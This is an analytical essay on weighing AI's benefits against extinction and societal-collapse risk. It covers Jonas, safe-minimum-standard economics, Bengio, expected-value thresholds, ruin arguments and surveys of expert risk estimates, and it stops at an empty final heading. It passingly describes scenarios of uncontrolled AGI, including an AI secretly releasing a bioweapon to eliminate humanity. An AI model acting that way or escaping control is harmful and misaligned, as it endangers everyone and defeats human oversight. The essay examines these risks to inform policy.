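Jonas therefore proposes a new rule, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He compares it with Immanuel Kant's test, under which you ask whether you could consistently will everyone to act on your principle. Jonas thinks humanity could pass Kant's test and still destroy itself, because there is no contradiction in wanting a happy present and no future. He concedes that the duty to keep humanity going needs a metaphysical basis, which logic alone can't supply. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes a later attempt by Jonas to provide one, on the grounds that responsibility can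 exist only where there are people, so our first responsibility is to make sure there are some.

Jonas writes that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and a planner who adds up utility has to reject it. But it avoids an objection to gentler versions of his view. If humanity's survival matters only because future people will enjoy their lives, a large enough increase in enjoyment could justify putting that survival at risk.

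In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas turned the duty into a rule about gambling. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, the rule forbids anyone to stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the ban to futures in which people survive but lose whatever makes their lives recognisably human. Jonas also wants people to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones because, he argues, our power to act has outgrown our power to predict. He recommends a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people should imagine distant disasters vividly enough to act on them.

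In 1973 Jonas even questioned whether a much longer life, the benefit that matters most in Jones's calculations, would be desirable. He didn't claim to have the answer, but he feared that if people lived far longer, fewer could be born and the world would lose those who see it with fresh eyes. Jones counts longer life as a pure gain, which raises his cut-off risk from about 5% to 29% when γ is 2. Anyone who shares Jonas's doubts should accept only a risk below 29%.

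### Assets with no substitute

Economists working on endangered species reached a similar position for more practical reasons. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, trace it to the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and to others who thought standard cost-benefit analysis was not cautious enough about the long run. Under a safe minimum standard, a society keeps enough of a species or habitat to avoid irreversible loss, and makes ordinary trade-offs only above that level.

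The standard makes most sense for things that nothing else can replace. Economists call forests, soils and fish stocks natural capital. Critical natural capital is the part that provides something essential that machines and money cannot replace.

Suppose a village lives off a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish. The stock grows by 200 tonnes a year, and the villagers catch 200 tonnes. If the stock falls below 400 tonnes, too few fish will be left to breed and it will die out. One year the villagers catch 900 tonnes, sell the extra 700 for $700,000 and spend the money on a fleet that can catch 1,000 tonnes a year. Only 300 tonnes of fish remain (1,000 + 200 − 900), so the stock will die out and the fleet will soon have nothing to catch. Yet an accountant who treats fish and boats as interchangeable will say the village is as rich as before, because it has $700,000 less in fish and $700,000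 more in boats.

The accountant should not have added the two values, because the village's sustainable catch is the smaller of what its boats can land and what the lake can replace. At first both were 200 tonnes. Later the boats could land 1,000 tonnes but the lake could replace none, so the sustainable catch was zero, and more boats would not raise it. Harris makes the same point about cancer drugs in a world where a pathogen has killed everyone.

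Yet the villagers could still have fished. If they had caught 400 tonnes that year, 800 would have remained, the stock would have survived, and the new boats might have been worth buying. A safe minimum standard would only stop them from reducing the stock to near the danger level, perhaps by keeping it above 500 tonnes in case the biologists were wrong. The villagers could also sell their boats and move to another lake, which humanity as a whole could not do.

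Most economists who favour the standard allow an exception. Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978) calls for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large", and treats how large is unacceptable as a question of distribution between generations. *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) uses a similar exception for "intolerable" costs. It studies endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers and concludes that the US Endangered Species Act is consistent with the approach. Harris's conclusion that benefits don't count at all is stricter, but it concerns people rather than endangered species.

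The standard also lost its original justification. Its supporters had derived it from game theory by assuming that society should choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. In *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, Ready and Bishop (1991) found that this assumption favours preservation in one game and extinction in another, equally plausible game.

Suppose that preserving a rare plant costs $10 million, that an epidemic costs $1 billion, and that society always chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If doctors know that the plant cures a disease that may or may not arrive, losing the plant could cost $1 billion, while keeping it costs only $10 million, so society should keep it. But if the disease is already here and nobody knows whether the plant cures it, the worst outcome of keeping the plant is that it doesn't work and society loses $1.01 billion. Without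 the plant the loss is $1 billion, so under the same rule society should let it die out. The rule doesn't help with decisions about AI either. If humanity might die out because of AI, or because of a pandemic that AI would have stopped, building AI and not building it have the same worst outcome.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of non-substitution to AI. They want societies to meet several "non-substitutable thresholds" at once, without maximizing any single goal. They draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a minimum for each social need and a maximum for each environmental pressure. In a hypothetical scenario, AI improves health, education and access to energy but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. Adding up these effects might show a net gain, but O'Neill and his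 colleagues would still object, because better health can't replace social cohesion.

By their own account, however, humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries and left billions of people without essentials. A government can't refuse to cross a line that the world crossed years ago, so it has to ask whether AI would bring the world closer to safety. In their scenario, AI brings it closer for some needs and moves it further away for others.

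### Bengio's precaution

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, points out that nobody can yet guarantee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do what its developers intend. He defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as human experts at practically any cognitive task. He argues that with so much at stake, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and that the probability of extinction should be "infinitesimal".

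Bengio's best-known precaution depends on perfect coordination. If every country and company could coordinate perfectly, he writes, they could agree to avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI", and would not strictly need to know how to control AGI. But they are competing, and a developer who holds back may only leave the experiment to someone less careful. So Bengio also asks for treaties, ways to verify them, and a great deal of research into controlling AI.

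Bengio says that any rational decision has to balance pros and cons, but that even a doubling of life expectancy would not be worth the risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom. Jones's model can give a different answer. In a survey Bengio cites, the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 5%, well below the model's 29% cut-off, under which longer lives would justify the risk. But that cut-off applies only when waiting would not make AI safer, and Bengio would rather slow down and use the time to reduce the danger, even if the cure for cancer came a little later. If a delay removed most of the danger and only postponed the benefits, it could be better than either rushing ahead or giving up on AI.

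### Extinction and damage to society

Bengio treats extinction and threats to democracy as separate risks. Harris tends not to separate them, and illustrates the same asymmetry with both a pathogen that kills everyone and an attack on the financial system. The argument is not equally strong in the two cases.

If humanity dies out, nobody is left to enjoy anything or to repair the damage. It is uncertain whether AI could cause this, and how likely it is. Evidence that AI can damage society is easier to find. Bengio notes that people already use AI to influence public opinion and spread distrust, and that autocratic governments use it to control dissent. But people can lose a great deal and still enjoy many benefits. Antibiotics work under a dictatorship, and countries can rebuild their institutions, as Spain did after Franco's death.

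Some damage to society might be permanent. Bengio fears that AGI could help autocrats stay in power, or even bring about an autocratic world government. If nobody could ever remove such a government, it might count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. Harris's argument would then be almost as strong as it is for extinction. But it would need evidence that the damage was permanent, and showing that AI has made people less trusting would not be enough.

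### Could AI protect the foundation?

Tristan Harris's argument sounds convincing partly because he chose cancer drugs as his example. A cancer drug can't stop an engineered pathogen, but a vaccine might, and AI could help researchers develop one. In an April 2026 conversation with him, Sam Harris said that Anthropic had announced a model that finds software flaws human developers had missed for decades, and that the company considered it unsafe for general release but was giving it to firms such as Microsoft. Criminals could use such a model to attack a bank, but the bank's engineers could use it to find and fix the flaws first. Tristan Harris has himself suggested using AI to improve laws and help governments keep up with technology.

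Harris is right that most of AI's benefits offer no protection against a catastrophe, but some exist to provide that protection and can sometimes prevent harm.

Bengio answers a broader version of the objection, that if everybody had an AGI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. He replies that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI. He also doubts that greater numbers would ensure victory, because attackers can choose a weapon that favours them. They could develop a bioweapon in secret and release it before anyone had a cure. Human attackers would risk dying of the disease themselves, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not.

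Whether a vaccine could stop an engineered virus depends heavily on speed. As a rough example, suppose a virus infects 1,000 people on the first day, and the number infected doubles every week. It would infect about a million people after ten weeks and about a billion after 20. A vaccine that took nine months, like the first ones for Covid-19, would come too late for almost everyone. If AI cut that time to ten weeks, the vaccine could save most of humanity, provided that factories could make billions of doses almost as quickly. But if the attacker infected a million people on the first day, the virus would have reached about a billion by the time the same vaccine was ready.

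Bengio's reply gives us reason to doubt AI defences, but not to leave them out of the comparison. Someone who holds the threshold view can include them by weighing risks to a foundation against benefits that protect it, while still refusing to count other benefits. On this version of the view, as under Bostrom's rule, a society may build an AI that prevents more extinction risk than it adds, even if it never cures cancer. But if the AI would do this by preventing pandemics, and specialised vaccine software could prevent the same pandemics without adding any risk, the society should build that software instead.

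## Whether the asymmetry rules out weighing

Tristan Harris told The Great Simplification that AI's downsides can undermine its upsides. If the things those benefits depend on survive, people keep their present welfare and gain whatever AI adds; otherwise, they have neither. Someone who weighs benefits against risks can accept this and include it in the calculation.

### The asymmetry as arithmetic

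Set present welfare at 1 and let b be the gain from AI, so that welfare is 1 + b if all goes well. Let r be the probability that AI destroys everything and leaves welfare at 0. Expected welfare with AI is (1 − r)(1 + b). Without AI it is 1, assuming for now that doing without AI is safe. A planner who goes by expected value should therefore go ahead only if

(1 − r)(1 + b) > 1,

which rearranges to

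r < b / (1 + b).

If AI would make people 5% better off, b is 0.05 and the planner should accept a risk of up to 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. If AI would double welfare, b is 1 and the limit is 50%. Jones's cut-offs come from the same rule, with his totals of discounted utility in place of 1 and 1 + b.

The asymmetry arises because the survival probability multiplies the benefits as well as present welfare. A planner who counts the gain whether or not anyone survives to enjoy it compares 1 − r + b with 1 and accepts any risk below b, when the correct limit is b/(1 + b). For a 5% gain, her limit is 5% instead of 4.8%, so the mistake hardly matters. For a gain that doubles welfare, she accepts anything short of certain destruction, when she should stop at 50%. The asymmetry therefore matters most to people who expect the most from AI. But the correct limit is above zero whenever b is, so the asymmetry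 alone never rules out taking some risk.

A similar rule covers damage short of extinction. If a failure wipes out the gains from AI and a share s of present welfare, the limit is b/(b + s). For example, if AI would add 5% to present welfare and a collapse of the banking system would remove a fifth of it, the planner should accept a risk of up to 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The value of s must reflect how long the damage lasts, since a collapse does far less harm if people recover from it in five years than if they never do.

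Many people will find a 50% limit on the risk of extinction appalling. The limit already takes the asymmetry into account, so they have to reject something else in the calculation.

### A ceiling on welfare

They could start by questioning whether b can be very large. If people can never be more than M times as well off as they are now, b can't exceed M − 1, and the acceptable risk can't exceed 1 − 1/M. If M is 1.25, for example, no benefit would justify a risk above 20%. Weighing alone can therefore give a planner a fixed ceiling on risk, as the threshold view requires.

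Jones's model has such a ceiling when γ is 2, because a year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never reach 7. Here M is 7/6, so the ceiling is 1/7, or about 14%, if nothing would ever change without AI. But Jones's planner expects ordinary growth without AI, and with his figures that growth would deliver half of the possible gain anyway. Jones therefore multiplies 1/7 by one half to get 1/14, which is the 7.1% limit for infinite consumption.

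The second factor depends on how heavily the planner discounts the future. It shrinks toward zero as she gets closer to giving every future year equal weight. If she weighted all years equally, even infinite consumption would justify no risk at all, because it would only speed up gains that growth would eventually bring, while extinction would destroy an endless future. An ordinary expected-value calculation can therefore lead to the kind of absolute ban that Jonas defended on different grounds.

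However, the ceiling exists only when γ is greater than 1, since utility otherwise has no upper limit. It also limits only how good a year can be, not how many years people live, which is why Jones's limit is so much higher when AI also halves the death rate. To keep the ceiling low despite medical advances, one has to argue that extra years, like extra money, are worth less and less.

### Lexical priority

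A stricter option is to give humanity's survival what John Rawls called lexical priority over other goods, rather than weighing them on the same scale. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the usual example that nobody should take an innocent life to spare other people a mild headache, no matter how many people would have one. Applied to AI, lexical priority would mean that cancer drugs and economic growth could only break ties between options that were equally good for humanity's survival.

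The ranking is clear enough when people know what will happen, but it is hard to apply when they don't. If any chance of losing the higher good is unacceptable, almost every action is unacceptable. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives the example of an absolute duty to keep promises. Any action might break a promise you have forgotten making, so every action would be wrong. Similarly, opening an airport slightly raises the chance that a terrible virus will spread, so a society that put survival first without exception would have to keep it closed.

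Expressing the priority by giving extinction an infinitely negative value makes matters worse. Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. She has three drugs that would cure him, but each could cause a fatal reaction, with respective probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Clearly she should choose the last. But if his death has an infinitely negative value, so does any chance of it, and all three drugs are equally bad. By the same calculation, a reckless AI developer would be no worse than a careful one.

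Bostrom's rule avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities directly, so the doctor would choose the safest drug. But even the smallest difference in probability then decides the choice. If giving up AI in medicine lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, the rule would require giving it up, however many patients died as a result.

Defenders of lexical priority usually reply that it should apply only above some probability. Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that such priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach's solution includes letting people ignore *de minimis* risks, those too small to matter to a decision. A society could then open the airport and still refuse a 1% risk of extinction, whatever it stood to gain.

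It is hard to see, though, what would make any particular number the right floor. Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely guard against risks of around one in a million, such as in aviation safety and asteroid defence, and nobody thinks them irrational. A society that takes these precautions can hardly call a one-in-a-million chance of extinction too small to consider. Yet the lower it sets the floor, the more ordinary activities it has to forbid. Wherever the floor is, a project with an extinction risk just above it is banned even if it would save a billion lives, while one with a risk just below it may go ahead for a much smaller benefit.

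Thresholds also have trouble with risks that add up. Suppose that the limit is 1% and that two companies each want to build an AI with an independent 0.9% chance of causing extinction. Each project passes, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%. Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal trials. Even if it is always wrong to punish an innocent person knowingly, a court might still convict someone whose guilt is very likely. But after enough such convictions, the court can be practically certain that it has punished somebody innocent. If a rule ignored risks below one in a million, a developer could get around it by dividing a project with a 1-in-10,000 risk into a thousand steps, each with a risk of one in ten million.

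The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk, so that whether a second company may go ahead depends on how much risk the first has taken. A fishing quota works like this. But then a regulator has to decide whether the total covers one country or the whole world, and one year or a century. If more companies want to take risks than the total allows, she also has to choose between them. She would presumably favour the projects with the largest benefits, so she would be weighing benefits and risks again, though only below the limit.

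One way to keep something close to lexical priority without infinite values appears in work by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, whose *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* is about what people who hold such priorities should do when they are unsure of the outcome. In Smith's illustration, one headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾ and so on, never quite reaching −2, while a death counts as −2, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But a 10% chance of a death counts as only −0.2, which is better than a certain headache, so probabilities matter again. Smith objects that the second person's headache counts for half as much as the first person's. Jones's ceiling avoids this fault because he limits the utility of each year of life in the same way for everybody.

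Awkward results alone are not a good reason to reject a floor. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one unpleasant feature. Reckless theories recommend risking enormous gains at terrible odds for something even bigger. Timid theories recommend giving up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. A strict limit on extinction risk looks timid, but Jones's planner with log utility, who would accept a 99% chance of extinction for infinite consumption, looks reckless, and most people would probably rather live under a timid planner.

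### Repeated gambles and ruin

A society that takes a 1% risk of extinction once has a 99% chance of surviving it. If it takes the same risk 100 times, its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their case for precaution on how repeated risks accumulate. They use "ruin" to mean an irrecoverable loss, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. Even if the chance of ruin is one in ten thousand per round, someone who never stops playing is certain to be ruined eventually. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

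Their principle is narrower than the one Andreessen attacks. It covers only harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, and it exempts risks that are practically zero, such as those from natural variations that life has survived for billions of years. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because accidents stay local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread. Someone could accept all of their mathematics and still think they misclassified the crops.

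The calculation applies to a risk that recurs without shrinking. If AI carries a 1% risk in its first year and researchers halve the risk every year after that, the total risk for all time is only about 2%. If every new generation of AI brings a fresh 1% risk, the chance of surviving 100 generations is the 37% given above. The ruin argument is therefore a strong reason to limit the total risk a society runs, but a much weaker reason to refuse a single risk that nobody will have to take again.

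Treating ruin as inevitable also ignores how soon it is likely to come, and nobody would be indifferent to that. Humanity already faces some chance of extinction every year, from asteroids for example, and if that chance never fell, humanity would certainly die out one day, with or without AI. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, it could expect to last 1,000 years, but at 1% a year, only 100.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how severe it is. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and no finite gain can make up for even a small chance of it. But if losing an endless future is an infinite loss, a permanent improvement to that future, such as a cure for cancer that nobody ever forgets, should be an infinite gain. Their argument seems to go wrong where they say that gains are "necessarily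 finite". It also has the problem illustrated by the doctor with three drugs.

Still, maximizing expected value can lead to strange results when the choice is repeated. Suppose that each generation of AI raises welfare by 5% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner accepts each one, since 1% is well below her 4.8% limit. After 100 generations, any survivors are about 131 times as well off as people are today. Expected welfare has risen 48-fold, yet there is a 63% chance that everyone is dead. The planner's calculations are correct, and she would have approved the whole series in advance. If welfare could never more than double, however, the gains would run out after about 14 generations and she would stop there, after accepting a total extinction risk of about 13%.

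### The ergodicity argument

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists go wrong earlier, by averaging over outcomes at all. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he imagines a coin toss that adds 50% to your wealth if it lands heads and takes away 40% if it lands tails. On average you gain 5%, so the bet looks good. But if you keep playing, you will get roughly as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Someone who starts with $1,000 and gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with about $5. The average over all possible players after 100 tosses is more than $130,000, because a few extremely lucky ones pull it up.

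A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, and Peters complains that an expected value describes what a person would get if she could share her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann propose judging gambles by how fast wealth grows over time instead. By that standard, a person would refuse the coin toss, because wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss.

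The argument appeals to people who worry about extinction because humanity has only one history. If humanity dies out, it gains nothing from the fact that it could have flourished.

Economists have criticized the proposal. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity and needs no parallel universes. Someone making a single choice for herself can imagine several outcomes and give each a weight, although only one will happen. They also describe a case in which following the growth rule leads to a terrible choice. You have $10,000 and must play three rounds of one of two games. The first game divides your wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves you with a fraction of a cent. The second multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000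 zeros. Almost everyone would choose the second game, which has a better than 99.9% chance of paying $10 million. But its rare loss is so large that its average growth rate is lower, so following the growth rule means choosing the first game.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with ordinary economics using an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe deposit. Suppose that shares return 4 percentage points more than the deposit on average, with a volatility of 20%. Under the growth rule, she should put 0.04/0.2², or 100%, of her money into shares. Expected utility theory, with the family of utility functions that Jones uses, divides that figure by γ. The two agree if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, the second gives only 50%. Toda adds that the growth rule has produced few testable predictions, and that he doesn't know what it would imply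 for someone who also has to decide how much to spend and save at different ages.

Peters presents the one experiment on the growth rule as a promising test. Neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave people about $150 and had them choose 312 times between gambles for fixed sums, and another 312 times between gambles for percentages of their wealth. People were more cautious with the percentages, as the growth rule predicts. Doctor and colleagues reply that the percentages were harder to work out, which alone may have made people cautious. In any case, the experiment tested how people bet, which doesn't establish how a government ought to bet.

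What the growth rule implies about extinction depends on how extinction is represented. If extinction counts as wealth falling to zero, the growth rate is minus infinity and no risk is acceptable, which brings back the problem of the airport. If extinction has a utility of zero, as in Jones's model, the growth rule corresponds to log utility, and with log utility his planner accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. Peters has a good argument against judging a long series of bets by its average payoff, but it mainly supports using a curved utility function, which Jones already does.

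### Extinction and the number of deaths

The model is weaker where, as Jones admits, its planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. In a world of 8 billion people, both have an expected toll of 800 million deaths and give each person a 10% chance of dying.

Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, even though it offers a 90% chance that nobody dies, while the alternative kills 800 million people for certain. If only the expected number of deaths matters, the two are equally bad. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse must believe that extinction destroys something besides the people it kills. Taleb and colleagues make this point when they write that complete destruction is not the same as ten times the destruction of a tenth, because people value a future that would cease to exist.

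The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. With today's population, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. Parfit believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. A surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for all that time.

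His comparison can go into the rule for r. Let the welfare of everyone who would live later be F times the welfare of people alive now. If AI benefits only people alive now, the planner should go ahead only if

(1 − r)(1 + b + F) > 1 + F,

so r must be below b/(1 + b + F). For an AI that doubles the welfare of people alive now, the limit is 50% when F is zero, but about 1% when F is 99. This case is more realistic than it may sound. If later generations would have cured cancer anyway, curing it sooner does little for them, but extinction would still cost them everything.

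If AI instead doubles welfare for every generation, F cancels out and the limit returns to 50%. Parfit's comparison is therefore a powerful objection to risking extinction for benefits that would have arrived anyway, but a much weaker one when the benefits are permanent and humanity could get them no other way. Even in the first case, it gives extinction a very large but finite weight, unless the future is endless. People who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only those who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, can reject the comparison altogether. For them F is zero, because extinction would leave no later people to have lost anything.

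Harris also can't use the comparison to defend everything he calls a foundation. A war that killed 99% of humanity would close nearly every bank and court, yet Parfit thought it far closer to peace than to extinction, because the survivors could start again. For a collapse of the financial system, or of trust in elections, the limit is still b/(b + s). How strict it is depends on how much people would lose and how long they would need to rebuild.

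## Whether the probabilities are good enough to weigh

These limits are useful only to someone who can tell whether the real risk is above or below them. When γ is 2, Jones's planner should turn down faster growth if the chance of extinction is above 4.9%, or above 29% if the growth comes with longer lives. Some experts put the chance at 0.1% or far lower, which would mean accepting both offers, while others put it at 50% or far higher, which would mean rejecting both.

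### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, the median had been 5%.

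The question sets no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but hold no power, so someone could answer 10% and still think extinction this century very unlikely. The organisers also suspect they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2023 round, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues gave different versions of the question to different researchers. The median probability of disaster was 5% from AI advances in general, but 10% from humans' inability to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the phrase about control seems to have doubled the median. A separate question asked how good or bad the outcome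 would be if AI outperformed humans at every task, and 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. On the questions about extinction itself, the share giving at least 10% was as high as 51%.

Questions about timing show the same problem. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 round gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the organisers asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

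The results also depend on who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Grace and her colleagues had checked for such a bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she complains that critics underestimate the survey's methods. Their check can't rule out that worried people within each group were more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect might be. When the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, and they thought self-selection was one likely reason.

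The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The corresponding medians for the period up to 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. People may therefore disagree about the danger largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

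Such a catastrophe could kill 800 million people and leave more than 7 billion alive, so the panel's 10% is not a probability of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked global institutions would need a further mechanism to kill everyone.

Other experts use the word "catastrophe" even more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so a million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times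 the $100 billion in the other example.

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with 12 current and former employees of three leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The interviewers admit that they found participants through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

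Dario Amodei's often-quoted 10–25% is his estimate of the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). People might survive such an outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his figure beside estimates by other well-known researchers, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" has no agreed meaning.

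The many estimates of 10% may look like more of a consensus than they are, because both people and AI models can repeat published figures. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published figures, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

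### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should leave such figures out of their decisions. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough because a probability should come from something other people can check.

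A probability could come from past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. AI that could end humanity has no obvious reference class. We could compare it with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped us out, or with the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans drove other animals extinct. These comparisons give very different probabilities, and we have no good way to choose between them.

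A tested theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has seen an asteroid kill a human population, but astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and use physics to estimate the damage. The danger from AI depends on machines that engineers haven't built yet and on how companies and governments will behave. No theory predicts these things nearly as accurately as orbital mechanics predicts the paths of asteroids.

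That leaves the forecaster's record. We trust weather forecasters partly because it rains on about 70% of the days when they say the chance is 70%. But good forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years and for which both outcomes are fairly common, so their records reveal little about their skill with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If no disaster happens, the second looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the first was right. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because it is a single event and nobody would be left to compare them afterward.

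Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They also suspect the experts' figures are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting company Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to collect forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker reason to trust the same people about extinction, since they will never have a record of predicting it.

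Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians use a probability to express how strongly someone believes something given their evidence, so they can assign one to an event that has never happened. They can also argue that a government that ignores the risk is acting as though the probability were low, even without stating a number. This seems right, so refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem. But the argument doesn't give the government any better reason to prefer 10% to 0.1%.

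Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked how they could be confident about which policies increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

The treatment of uncertainty can also change the estimate. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%, almost all of it from the higher figure. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is only 2%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that the ordinary average misleads when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and calculates a best estimate of about 1.6%. But a planner who goes by expected value should use the ordinary average of her own beliefs, because she has a 50% chance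 of facing the 20% risk. Bates's method is better suited to describing what a group of experts typically think.

### Working back from the decision

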